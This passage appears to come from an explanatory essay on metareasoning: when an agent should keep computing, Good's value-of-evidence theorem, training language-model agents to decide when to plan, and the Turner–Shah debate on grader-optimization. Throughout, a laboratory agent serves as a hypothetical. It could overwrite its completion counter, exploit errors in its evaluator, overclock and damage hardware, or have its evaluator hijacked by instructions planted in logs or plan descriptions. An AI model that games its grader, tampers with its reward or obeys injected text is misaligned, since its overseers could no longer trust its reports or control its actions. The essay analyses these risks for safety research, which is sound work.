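$$\int_{U_{\text{best}}}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x - U_{\text{best}})\,dx$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the new score. Suppose the laboratory agent could run a detailed thermal simulation of one plan, with 80 as the score to beat and a normal distribution for the new score.

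| Average new score | Standard deviation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.004 |

The plan in the last row is hardly worth any thought. If no result of further thought could change the agent's choice, the gain from thinking is exactly zero and the agent can prune the branch, as alpha-beta search does.

The expected gain from calculating further rises with the spread of possible scores, because the agent can act on a high score and ignore a low one. But if the spread comes from a noisy evaluator and the agent doesn't correct for the noise, the least reliable calculations will appear the most worth doing.

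Russell's program for the board game Othello repeatedly carries out the calculation with the highest net value. When no calculation has a positive net value, it makes the move with the best score. It won six games and lost two against an alpha-beta program that searched six moves ahead, while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games is a small sample, but the reduction in search is large. Both programs used the same evaluator, so the match tested how efficiently they searched. It didn't test whether metareasoning protects a program from moves that its evaluator overrates.

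### Looking one step ahead

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible sequence of calculations is intractable, but that some metareasoning can still be better than none. The usual shortcut, which *Selecting Computations* calls the myopic policy, is to judge each calculation as if it were the last one before the agent acts.

The shortcut fails when no single calculation would change the agent's mind but several together might. Suppose a faster plan is worth 100 if two fans both work and 50 otherwise, and each fan has an even chance of working. The faster plan is worth 62.5 on average, so the agent prefers another plan worth 80. Each check of a fan reduces the agent's utility by 1. Checking only one fan gains nothing, because even if it works, the faster plan's expected value rises only to 75. But if the agent also checks the second fan whenever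 the first one works, it has a 25% chance of finding that the faster plan is worth 100. The expected gain is 5, minus an average of 1.5 for the checks. An agent that looks only one step ahead checks neither fan and misses the net gain of 3.5.

Hay and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the myopic policy favours another calculation, the best possible policy does too. The myopic policy therefore never stops too late, though it can stop too early. They also prove that stopping is right when the myopic policy favours it now and would still favour it after any result that further thinking could produce. The fan example does not meet this condition, because once one fan has passed its check, checking the other has a value of 9.

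Their alternative, the blinkered policy, considers a series of calculations about one plan while ignoring calculations about the others. It would find the value of checking both fans, since both checks concern the same plan. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the same weakness of the one-step assumption in agents that must choose between acting and thinking at every step. The assumption makes the value of thinking much easier to estimate, but it leaves out later opportunities to improve the plan.

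The shortcut can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald call it "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but their first Othello program used it and soundly beat an alpha-beta program.

An agent can also limit its thinking without predicting what each calculation will show. Sproull compares the expected utility of the current plan with an upper bound on what any plan could achieve. The laboratory's machines can finish at most 120 simulations, so if the current plan is worth 80, more planning can gain at most 40. Sproull calls this a crude approximation because it uses the largest possible gain instead of the expected gain, which would be better.

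Hay and colleagues give a sharper limit on the number of calculations. Under the best policy, the average number is at most the expected value of knowing every plan's true worth, divided by the cost of one calculation. If perfect knowledge would add 10 units of utility and each calculation costs half a unit, the average is at most 20.

On a particular night, the number of simulations could be much higher. Suppose one plan succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. A simulated success of the second plan followed by a simulated failure leaves the agent exactly as uncertain as before. If each simulation uses few enough resources, the agent should then keep simulating, and no fixed number of simulations guarantees that it will stop, although very long runs are very unlikely. An agent with a deadline therefore needs a separate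 limit on its thinking time.

Some common search methods have no rule for when to stop searching and act. UCT, a popular method for Monte Carlo tree search, lacks one because its mathematics assumes an endless series of trials. That mathematics comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines, where every trial costs real money. Hay and colleagues object that a simulated trial takes about the same amount of computation whether the plan is good or bad, so UCT avoids low-scoring plans too strongly. For the laboratory agent, simulating a burnt-out chip uses only computing time, so it can examine dangerous plans closely as long as it doesn't carry them out.

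### Good's theorem and the plan that appears worth 110

So far, the plan that appears worth 110 has really been worth 110. Now suppose that half of such finds are really worth −50, because the evaluator has missed some damage to the hardware. The average find is then worth

$$0.5 \times 110 + 0.5 \times (-50) = 30$$

An agent that always switches to whatever plan its search finds gives up a plan worth 80 for one worth 30 on average. This happens after 20% of searches, so searching changes the expected result by $0.2 \times (30 - 80) = -10$, while the agent expected to gain 6. The agent cannot discover the mistake by calculating the value of computation, because it uses the same faulty estimates in that calculation.

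If the agent knows its error rate, it values the find at 30, so it keeps the plan worth 80 and loses only the time it spent searching. If a fraction $b$ of the finds are bad, a find is worth $110 - 160b$ on average. The agent should act on it only if that exceeds 80, which requires $b$ to be below about 19%.

The agent does even better if it can tell good finds from bad ones. Suppose a thermal simulation always reveals which kind it has found. Half the finds are worth 30 more than the current plan, so searching and testing together gain $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 30 = 3$. They are worth doing if together they take less effort than three simulations.

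I. J. Good proved a general form of this result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states it as a theorem that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. (Frank Ramsey had made a similar argument in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931.) Suppose the evidence can have several results $E_k$. The theorem follows from

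$$\max_A \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A \mid E_k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_A EU(A \mid E_k)$$

On the left, the agent chooses one plan for all possible results. On the right, it sees the result first and can pick the best plan for each one. The right side cannot be lower, because the agent could still pick the same plan every time.

Evidence is rarely certain, and a quick thermal estimate might only raise the probability that the fan is weak. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to agents that update on uncertain information using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule.

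The theorem holds only under certain assumptions, though. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and goes through them. Getting the evidence must use no time or other resources, and it must not change how well the plans would turn out. The agent must also update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best plan by those beliefs.

The theorem needs adapting before it applies to thinking, because a perfectly coherent agent would already know the result of every calculation. A real agent doesn't, so Hay and colleagues treat the result of a calculation as an unknown quantity with its own probabilities, like a reading from an instrument. The theorem then guarantees that thinking doesn't lower expected utility according to those probabilities. The agent that trusts every find gives bad finds a probability of zero, so it satisfies the theorem by its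 own estimates, but the guarantee doesn't cover the ten simulations it actually loses.

### When danger is a reason to stop

An agent that knows half the plans it finds are bad could either stop searching or discount those plans. Discounting them is safer than trusting them, and the agent can still benefit from any that remain worth acting on. If no discounted plan can beat the current one, the agent should stop because searching wastes time. Sproull similarly wrote that planning in general "can at worst cause wasted effort", but that is true only if the agent handles the results properly and the planning changes nothing else.

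Some agents cannot correct for their errors. The tree-search agent, for example, has no step for discounting a suspicious score. Suppose a separate program controls how long the search runs and can take into account that half of what the search finds is bad. It cannot change the scores, so it can only allow a search worth −10 or stop it. It should stop the search even if computing time is unlimited. If no part of the system has access to the error rate, the designers have to set the limit on search time.

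Thinking can also corrupt the evaluator. Suppose the agent is looking for a better plan in old job logs, and some of them contain instructions that would change how it scores plans. If the logs are harmless, reading them really does gain 6. If they corrupt the evaluator, the agent will carry out a plan worth −50, which is 130 below what it has. With a probability $p$ of corruption, reading the logs is worth

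$$6(1-p) - 130p = 6 - 136p$$

so the agent should leave them alone if $p$ is above about 4.4%. It has to make this judgment before it reads them. Afterwards it may no longer have a sound estimate of its own error rate to correct with.

Finally, thinking may itself affect the environment. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats choosing calculations as a decision problem whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are calculations. It assumes that calculations "have no external effects", so a calculation can only be a mistake if it uses too many resources. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Such an agent may have to interact with its environment to get an observation, and a tool that returns information may also carry out actions on the screen.

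Sproull recognized that a test can itself cause harm, but did not recognize the same problem for planning. His examples are a medical test that may make the patient worse and an X-ray that adds to the patient's total exposure. If a one-minute trial of higher clock speeds has a 1% chance of destroying the laboratory's machines, the expected loss is $0.01 \times 1{,}080 = 10.8$ simulations, more than the search could gain. The agent can account for this by subtracting both the expected harm of a calculation or test and the resources it uses from its expected benefit.

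### The cost of deciding whether to think

Estimating the value of a calculation is itself a calculation. The agent could first estimate whether that estimate is worth making, but this would take another calculation, and so on. Thorstad calls this the regress problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* and reviews two replies to it. Some philosophers weaken the requirements of rationality, so that an agent with limited time need not do exactly the right amount of thinking. Others judge the agent's behaviour by the deliberation that led to it. On that view, an agent could rationally take the plan worth 80 even though a better plan was available.

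A programmer has to decide how many levels of checking are worthwhile. Suppose half the laboratory agent's searches have a net value of 4, and the other half find nothing and lose 2. If the agent always searches, it gains 1 on average. A check that uses up 0.5 and always identifies the useless searches raises this to $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so it is worth running. A second check, on whether to run the first, could save at most that 0.5, and the possible savings from further checks soon become too small to matter.

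This argument depends on the first check being reliable. If that check sometimes lets through a search that ends with destroyed hardware, a second check could save far more than 0.5. The designers may then want an independent check, even if it seems to waste computing time on most nights.

Agents usually avoid the regress by following a rule worked out beforehand, such as checking their progress at fixed intervals. Suppose a search can become useless at any moment, and does so after an hour on average. Each check uses as much computation as half a simulation, and each minute of useless searching wastes as much as a tenth of one.

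| Time between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of useless searching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30.3 | 0.05 | 30.3 |
| 25 minutes | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 7.9 | 8.5 |

An agent that checks every minute uses far more resources on checking than it saves. The best interval is about 23 minutes, but making it a few minutes longer or shorter changes the total resources used very little, so a rough rule is good enough.

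A more flexible stopping rule can depend on how the search is going. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* describes one for algorithms that can stop at any time with a usable answer and improve it if given longer. The rule accounts for how unpredictable the improvement is, how quickly an answer loses value with delay, how well the monitor can judge the current answer, and how much overhead the monitoring adds. The laboratory agent's evaluator might overrate the latest plan, so its accuracy would need particular attention.

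*Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) shows how to calculate the best monitoring rule from a model of how long a task takes, the resources it uses and the value of meeting the deadline. Without such a model, the agent can learn the same rule from experience by temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly adjusts each prediction towards the next one. Either way, most of the reasoning about when to think happens in advance, so the agent only has to apply the rule, though the rule may be wrong if conditions change.

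### Training language models to decide when to plan

Language-model agents face the same choice, because they can write out a plan before acting or simply act. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained agents to make it for themselves. They define the benefit of planning as the expected improvement in future reward from replacing the current plan with a new one. Against this they set three costs:

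$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

An agent that keeps thinking uses more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) and more time, and changing plans too often causes instability.

The first experiments used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, without further training. One test was Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. In the other, the agent had to find its way through a network that it could see only in part. The model was told either never to plan or to plan at fixed intervals, as often as every step. In both tests it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most.

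So extra thinking made the results worse, even without counting the computation it used. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an agent that judged its plans correctly would ignore a poor new plan and keep the old one, but the language model often switched. Paglieri and colleagues hypothesize that the longer text may also have drawn the model's attention away from important information. If so, planning impaired the judgment the model needed to use the plan well.

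Telling the model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was therefore trained in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 recorded games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to its game score minus a penalty for the tokens in its plans.

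The smaller, trained model scored 0.387 in Crafter, against 0.379 for the larger, untrained model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens is the stronger result, because the difference in score is small and only the smaller model was trained on the game. Without the recorded examples, a model that learned to plan by reinforcement did worse than one that learned to play without planning. With a higher penalty for tokens, the model wrote fewer and shorter plans without playing much worse.

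The three drawbacks considered in this work are token use, latency and instability, and they don't include harm. The training explicitly penalizes only token use. Latency was effectively zero because the game waited for the agent, and instability mattered only through the score. Harm also counts only if it lowers the score, as when the agent dies in the game. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* similarly weighs the usefulness of reasoning, tool use and checking against the time they add, although it notes that some of these steps act on the environment.

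This omission would matter if the laboratory's designers trained their agent the same way, with the completion counter as its reward. Training would encourage the agent to plan more whenever planning led it to overwrite the counter, and any token penalty small enough to allow useful planning would fail to prevent this. A separate penalty for harm could help, but the designers would have to measure the harm with something the agent couldn't overwrite.

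## Can an agent foresee that a search will fool its own evaluator?

An agent that can evaluate its own searches might also guard against overrated plans by predicting which ways of searching would end with a plan that fools its evaluator, and avoiding them. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, two AI safety researchers, started a long argument about this in 2022. Much of it concerns what the agent is trying to achieve and how it could know that its own judgment is wrong.

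### Seeking a high grade

Turner and Baker considered designs with an actor that proposes plans and a grader, another name for an evaluator, that scores them. In their example, the designers want diamonds. The grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. The grade of a plan $A$ is

$$G(A) = U(A) + e(A)$$

where $U(A)$ is its true utility and $e(A)$ is the grader's error. To this actor, a point of error is worth exactly as much as a point of utility.

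In the laboratory, reordering the queue might finish 80 simulations and receive an accurate grade of 80. Another plan would finish only 40, but an error of 60 raises its grade to 100. An actor that wants high grades chooses the second plan even if it knows about the error, and it has a reason to study the grader for more errors. An agent that wants finished simulations reorders the queue if it knows about the error. If it doesn't know, it also chooses the second plan, but without having looked for errors to exploit.

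Turner calls the grade-seeker's motive grader-optimization. A person who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he is a grader-optimizer only if his sole goal is to find the plan he would rate most fun. A grader-optimizer doesn't have to tamper with its grader, which can be a mathematical function that no action could alter. Turner (2022), in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, illustrates the distinction with two stories about a man called Bill. In the first, Bill finds his diamonds missing, considers calling the police, and cuts his thinking short because time matters. He is a grader-optimizer only in the second, where he wants only to believe that he has diamonds and so studies psychology to learn how to delude himself.

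An agent that picks the plan its grader rates highest out of all possible plans can fail in a similar way without that motive, because those plans include every one that the grader badly overrates. Turner and Baker give examples for three graders.

| Grader | A plan that could exploit it |
|---|---|
| People who study the plan for 5,000 years and then give a number | A series of commands that impairs their judgment, so that they stop early and give a huge number |
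| A formula that counts the diamonds predicted to exist in 100 years | Produce many diamonds that last only until the count |
| A learned detector of diamonds | Make objects that set off the detector but aren't diamonds |

They expect the same trouble with simpler goals, such as planting flowers. One exception is a rule that gives a score of 1 to one specified plan and 0 to every other plan. This rule has no errors to exploit, but the designers must already know the right plan to write it.

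### The two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference in motives with a story about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she makes him want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while in the other she makes him want to work hard and behave well.

At first both boys do their homework. But the boy who wants high evaluations chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, which includes her mistakes. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that involves him, and the boy begins to spend time near the gym. Later he studies the model. He might discover that it returns 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, for a plan to write strange symbols on a blackboard and tilt his head at a certain angle, and he would then do that instead of his homework.

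The boy who wants to work hard does not need the symbols. In a longer version of his story, he meets friends before class and they start talking about a video game. He predicts that he would still be thinking about the game during his maths lesson, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He judges the conversation by how it would affect his later thinking, and an agent needs to make the same sort of forecast to restrain its own search.

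The story doesn't explain how the mother gave her son the right desire. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why the boy wouldn't instead come to value doing difficult things, and so enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a related argument about helper models, which help make a main AI system safe. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if training rewards it for the helper's output, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output, as when the helper only inspects the main system's internal workings. This supports Turner and Baker's view that incentives matter, but it doesn't show that an agent with good incentives would recognize its own errors.

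### The argument for self-restraint

The case for an agent that restrains its own search has four steps:

1. A reflective agent evaluates ways of searching as well as plans.
2. It predicts that an argmax over all possible plans would return one that fools its evaluator.
3. It predicts that carrying out such a plan would serve its values badly.
4. It therefore searches in some other way.

One commenter illustrated the argument with an imagined program trace, the list of nested steps that a program prints when it fails. The main program calls a deliberation step, which lists every plan and passes the list to an argmax step, which runs the grader on each plan, including the ones that fool it. The program predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan, but it has no step for the question "What do I think would happen if I generated plans using method Y?" The commenter expects an agent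 that asked this question to discard the method.

To answer the question, the agent has to estimate the value of a search method $m$:

$$V(m) = \sum_A P(m \text{ returns } A)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(A) \mid m \text{ returns } A\bigr]$$

The second factor is a plan's expected utility given that this search returned it, which can be much lower than the plan's score. A wide search tends to return overrated plans, so when it returns a plan, that is evidence against the plan.

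Suppose the laboratory has its larger machines, and the agent can search in two ways. The narrow search tries ten variations on queue orders that the staff have used, and it returns a plan worth 82. The wide search tries every sequence of commands it can generate, and it returns a plan that scores 110. Only 30% of those plans are really worth 110, and the rest are worth −50. An agent that goes by the scores compares 110 with 82 and searches widely. An agent that uses the formula gets

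$$0.3 \times 110 + 0.7 \times (-50) = -2$$

and chooses the narrow search.

If a fraction $f$ of the wide search's plans are bad, the wide search is worth $110 - 160f$, so the narrow one is better whenever $f$ is above 17.5%. The agent needs a reasonable estimate of $f$, but it doesn't need to know which plans would fool it, just as a shopper can avoid a website with many fake reviews without knowing which ones are fake. This makes the argument more plausible than it may first appear.

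### An agent that cannot doubt its evaluator

Many planners fail at the first step because a fixed procedure decides how they search. Shah objected that even a more flexible agent might have no reason to mistrust its grader. An agent can conclude that its grader is mistaken only if it has some standard other than the grade. Designers could build an agent without such a standard, and it would choose the plan with the highest grade. Shah's example is AIXI, which maximizes a reward that comes from outside itself. AIXI would gain nothing, by its own standard, from giving up that aim.

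A defender of Turner's view conceded that he had claimed too much. He had pictured a grader that predicts a plan's consequences and then scores them. An agent could find that such a grader had predicted the wrong consequences, but it would have no grounds for rejecting its scores.

That limit matters in the laboratory. If the agent underestimates the risk of burnt-out chips, putting it at 1%, that is a mistake by its own standard, because destroyed machines finish no simulations. But if the designers wrongly set the penalty for destroyed hardware at −50, the agent has not predicted anything wrongly. It might correctly predict that a wide search would lead to more overclocking, and approve of the search for that reason.

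### By what standard is the evaluator wrong?

Vivek Hebbar, a participant in the discussion, suggested that the agent ultimately cares about an idealized utility function, $U_{\text{ideal}}$, and that its evaluator, $\text{Eval}$, is only an attempt to approximate that function. The agent can then use $\text{Eval}$ to assess the plan "compare a huge number of plans by $\text{Eval}$ and carry out the winner". The evaluator can account for the fact that some plans would score very highly by $\text{Eval}$ but be bad by $U_{\text{ideal}}$, and that the comparison would probably select one of them. It therefore gives the search plan a low score. By the same reasoning, the agent would replace its evaluator if it expected another to approximate $U_{\text{ideal}}$ better.

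A flawed evaluator can detect that it has flaws if it has a model of the world, because that model can include the evaluator itself. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high has no such model, so it can't reveal its own error.

A commenter objected that he couldn't be trying to approximate his idealized utility function, because he didn't know what it was. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what a person would want after learning more and thinking for longer. He had read about that idea on a blog, and he asked what he could have been approximating before then. He had more ordinary reasons to believe his judgment was flawed. He had done things he later regretted, and he had seen other people fall for propaganda and bad ideas. His remedies were to study these mistakes, talk to selected people, work through ethical dilemmas and improve his explicit reasoning.

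Another participant turned this into a simpler framework, with one method for judging a plan in advance and another for judging it afterwards. For example, an investor may discover that a strategy was much riskier than he thought, or someone may try coffee on a friend's advice and find it disgusting. The agent can compare the two judgments without knowing any ideal function.

Hindsight would help the laboratory agent with some errors more than others.

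| Error | What the agent finds in the morning | Does it learn of the error? |
|---|---|---|
| It overrates a queue order | Fewer finished files than it predicted | Yes |
| It takes the counter for the simulations | A reading of 10,000, as it predicted | No |
| It puts a 10% risk of damage at 1% | 95 finished simulations on nine nights out of ten | Usually not before the damage |

If the agent confuses the counter with the simulations, it will make the same mistake when it looks back. If the error destroys hardware, the agent may not be running in the morning to review it. So hindsight is least useful for the problems where the laboratory most needs it, which are tampering and irreversible damage.

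Turner responded to Hebbar that people don't need an idealized utility function in addition to their ordinary values. In his account, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, which he calls shards. Each shard is active in certain situations, and shards also guide decisions about what to think about next. This account seems sufficient for errors of prediction. An agent that wants finished simulations doesn't need a theory of ideal values to ask whether a search method would lead to more of them. The account helps less when the shards themselves are wrong.

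### Predicting a flaw the agent has never met

The agent may know of a specific flaw, such as its evaluator ignoring heat. It may know only that its evaluator is unreliable in some area, such as high clock speeds, because it has little data there. Or nothing in its experience may suggest the flaw. Then it has to rely on general knowledge, such as the fact that the winner of a very large comparison tends to have too high a score. The commenter who imagined the trace thought a future language model might only need to read an article about the optimizer's curse.

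General knowledge gives the agent a reason for caution, but it doesn't give it the value of $f$. To estimate that, the agent could run the wide search many times and test the winning plans in a reliable simulator. If a bad plan is worth −50, it needs 16 good results in a row to be 95% confident that $f$ is below 17.5%. If a bad plan destroys the hardware and is worth −1000, the wide search is better only when

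$$110 - 1110f > 82$$

which requires $f$ to be below about 2.5%. The agent would then need about 118 good results in a row. Tests of plans from the narrow search wouldn't count, since they reveal little about what the wide search selects. And a simulator that shares the evaluator's flaw would pass the bad plans too.

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the planners' own predictions did not indicate that longer searches were making their plans worse. But those planners had no record of their past failures to learn from, so the experiments don't test whether an agent with such a record could have stopped itself.

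Turner acknowledges that reflective agents could still make serious mistakes. *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* includes a reader's counterexample about the boy who wants to work hard. He reads some popular neuroscience and comes to believe that he gets distracted partly because he hasn't had brain surgery to make him more hardworking. He asks a friend to operate on him and dies. Turner agrees that this could happen, but points out that the boy wasn't trying to fool himself. That distinction affects how often such mistakes occur, but not how bad they are.

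### Plans that mislead the evaluator while it considers them

An evaluator usually misjudges a plan because it knows too little about the plan. But some plans might damage the agent's judgment while it evaluates them. In Turner's extreme case, the plan involves a simulated superintelligence. To predict what the plan would do, the agent has to imagine what the superintelligence would say, and what it imagines persuades it to approve the plan.

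The laboratory agent could face a much simpler version of this problem, similar to the job logs that could corrupt its evaluator. Suppose the evaluator is a language model that reads a description of each plan, and one description includes an instruction to give the plan the highest score. If the evaluator follows such instructions, plan evaluation can't reject the plan. The agent has to reject it before reading the description, which search evaluation could do based on, for instance, where the text came from.

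One commenter said that if he were among the people who had 5,000 years to grade a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 carefully improving himself and his AI assistants without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure that he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error code. This would prune the plan without evaluating it, but only if the agent treats the error code as a reason to drop the plan. It would also remove any good plan that the grader is afraid to read.

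Misleading plans can also come from inside the agent. In Turner's example, a person's desire for luxury proposes buying a golden laptop and emphasizes that the purchase would help other people by stimulating the economy. The proposal is designed to win the support of the person's altruism, as in ordinary motivated reasoning. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to negotiate an agreement among its values. He doesn't explain in detail how this would happen, and an agent whose parts mislead one another may have trouble negotiating.

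### Turner's pseudocode

Turner sketched a program for an agent that wants diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the consequences and scores them by the number of diamonds. It then gets five possible changes to the plan from its world model, tries each one, and keeps any that raises the score.

The printed program has a bug. After it creates a modified plan, `newPlan`, it runs `conseq = self.world_model.getConseq(plan)`, which predicts the consequences of the old plan. If the world model is deterministic, the score never rises, so the agent keeps its plan to do nothing. If the predictions vary at random, the agent accepts a change whenever the old plan happens to score higher. The program also carries out its plan after every batch of five changes, although a comment in the code describes making changes until no more improvements are found.

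Turner noted that the sketch left a lot out, and the slips are easy to fix. A bigger omission is that the program always samples changes in the same way and never asks whether it should. Here is a corrected version for the laboratory with that question added:

```
plan = do_nothing
best = score(predict(plan))
while time_remains():
    method = choose_search(plan)    # search evaluation
    if method is None:
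        break
    for change in method.propose(plan):
        new_plan = plan.modify(change)
        new_score = score(predict(new_plan))
        if new_score > best:
            plan = new_plan
            best = new_score
            break
execute(plan)
```

The function `choose_search` estimates $V(m)$ for each available method and returns nothing if no method is worth running. In his comments, Turner allows a plan to include a different kind of search, so his agent could assess that search by scoring the plan that contains it. But the agent would still find such plans using the same unexamined sampling step.

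Without `choose_search`, the corrected program fails in the laboratory. It starts with doing nothing, which scores 0, and switches to reordering the queue, which scores 80. If its world model puts the risk of damage at 1%, it then switches to raising the clock speeds, which it scores at 84.05. Making small changes to one plan still amounts to an argmax, because the program switches whenever a new plan scores higher and so finishes with the highest-scoring plan it has tried. In 200 batches of five, it could try a thousand plans.

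The agent's safety therefore depends on which plans get proposed. Shah made this point in response to the idea that a realistic agent would generate only two or three plans and choose among them. In his comment on *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, he considered four ways in which those few plans might be safe:

- They resemble plans that people or AI systems have tried before. This would improve safety for a while, but eventually people will want new kinds of plans.
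- They come from a safe subset of all plans. Somebody then has to identify the subset and explain why the agent would stay within it.
- The agent's values select them. The designers then have to give the agent the right values.
- Nothing selects them strongly. In that case the agent probably isn't very capable.

### More intelligent agents and less careful rivals

A more intelligent agent implicitly considers more plans, so self-restraint may become harder as the agent improves. Turner raised this objection himself in an imagined exchange with the researcher Nate Soares. Turner replied that an agent which cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that deluded it, and would reject any self-improvement it expected to do so.

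The reply works if the agent's knowledge of its own errors grows as fast as its search. In an earlier example, a safety check missed one dangerous plan in a hundred, and an agent that generated 10,000 plans had a 4.9% chance of choosing a dangerous one. To generate a million plans at the same risk, the agent would need a check that missed only one in 10,000. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* similarly lists the main system's computing resources among the factors that make an exploit more likely. Intelligence could improve both the check and the search, but not necessarily at the same rate.

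Turner also argued that a sensible agent would close off large parts of the search to save resources. A critic in a 2023 discussion asked why the plans that an agent skips for lack of time should be the dangerous ones. His example was a planner that chooses a course of events $h$ with probability

$$P(h) \propto P_{\text{model}}(h)\,e^{\hat U(h)/T}$$

where $P_{\text{model}}(h)$ is how likely the world model finds $h$ and $\hat U(h)$ is its estimated utility. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the planner favours high scores, and as $T$ approaches zero the planner approaches argmax. If the model has a simple tree-like structure, a method called belief propagation can do the calculation exactly without listing the possibilities one by one. Such a planner takes every plan into account at little cost, and there is no moment at which it could decide not to think about one of them.

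In the laboratory example, suppose the model gives overwriting the counter a probability of one in a million, and the evaluator wrongly scores it at 10,000. Reordering the queue scores 80 and has almost all the remaining probability. At $T = 10$, the planner is virtually certain to overwrite the counter. Reordering the queue becomes more likely than overwriting the counter only when the temperature is above about 718. But at that temperature the planner hardly distinguishes good plans from poor ones, since finishing 80 simulations instead of 40 makes a plan only 6% more likely.

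Restrained agents might also be less competitive. One commenter argued that an agent that doesn't use argmax will lose a fair fight against one that does. Turner called this backwards, because an argmax agent must spend effort protecting its evaluator against its own search. Either could be right, depending on how often the wide search goes wrong. With the laboratory's figures, if a bad plan is worth −50, the unrestrained agent does better when fewer than 17.5% of its plans are bad.

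An unrestrained agent can also look better than it is. If 5% of its plans destroy the hardware and the rest finish 110 simulations, its average is

$$0.95 \times 110 + 0.05 \times (-1000) = 54.5$$

which is well below the careful agent's 82. Yet it has a 60% chance of going ten nights without an accident, and it finishes 28 more simulations on each of those nights. A laboratory that compared the two agents for ten nights would probably choose the wrong one.

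Another critic thought Turner and Baker were avoiding the main difficulty. Developers may build planning into powerful AI systems because it works, and systems may learn to plan without anyone intending it. The critic knew of no safe substitute that was equally powerful, and thought the nearest thing to a solution was to keep a similar planning algorithm but give it a utility function that didn't reward harming people. Turner answered that he wanted to abolish only designs that require a grader no possible plan can fool, not planning itself. He acknowledged that he had no way to get all the benefits of search without the risks, and that an agent with bad values would still be deadly.

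### Does a directly held value need less accuracy?

Turner's strongest claim is that an agent's values can be imperfect without disaster, whereas a grader must be right about every plan the agent might find. If one person prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white ones, both will make diamonds. Someone whose liking for sweets consists of many small habits will still like them after losing one of those habits. But if a grader wildly overrates one plan among billions, a thorough search may find it.

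One critic replied that the problem lies with simple graders that never change. The critic said a grader could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average the results, and would work just as well after losing a few patterns. It could also lower a plan's score for seeming suspicious and learn from its mistakes. The critic also argued that a directly held value can go wrong in the same way, because the agent's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. After further discussion with the critic, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to unclear writing. He added a note defining a grader-optimizer as an actor that mainly or only optimizes the grader's output, so an agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer.

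Shah extended the objection about differing ideas by imagining an agent that values diamonds and discovers that it can save energy by allowing some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it is no longer a diamond, and its search for savings will keep producing doubtful cases. The laboratory agent would have the same difficulty if it could finish 160 simulations by running them at lower precision. It wants finished simulations and isn't trying to fool itself, but it has to decide whether these count, and its search will produce many versions to judge.

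Defenders of direct values respond that grader-optimization gives designers the two difficult tasks of making the actor care about the grade and building a grader that the actor can't exploit. With direct values, they argue, designers only have to make the agent care about the right thing.

Shah thought both difficulties came from the deeper problem of evaluating an AI system's plans accurately. Designers shape an agent's values by rewarding some behaviour in training. If they reward the agent for pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, it may learn to value pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty transparent rocks, it may later fill the world with quartz. To avoid this, they have to judge its behaviour correctly, and if they can do that, they already have a good grader.

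He conceded that the argument was loose. Perhaps designers who evaluate plans with 80% success could give an agent good enough values, while a safe grader would need more than 99%. The dispute depends heavily on whether this is true, and nobody in the exchange had measurements to settle it. In Turner's favour, training exposes the agent's values only to behaviour that occurs in training, while a grader in use has to withstand whatever the finished agent can think of. Against him, a small training mistake can leave the agent valuing the wrong thing, which it will then pursue with all its ability.

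The debate ended closer to agreement than it began. Shah and his main opponent both thought that methods for reading an AI system's internal reasoning might let people see why it favours a plan. The opponent still found direct values more promising, because a grader-optimizer would not want to preserve the restraints on it. Shah said that if forced to choose, he would currently pick grader-optimizers. People don't know exactly what they want an AI system to value, and he thought it might be easier to have it follow a process they approve of.

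### Directing, limiting and opposing a search

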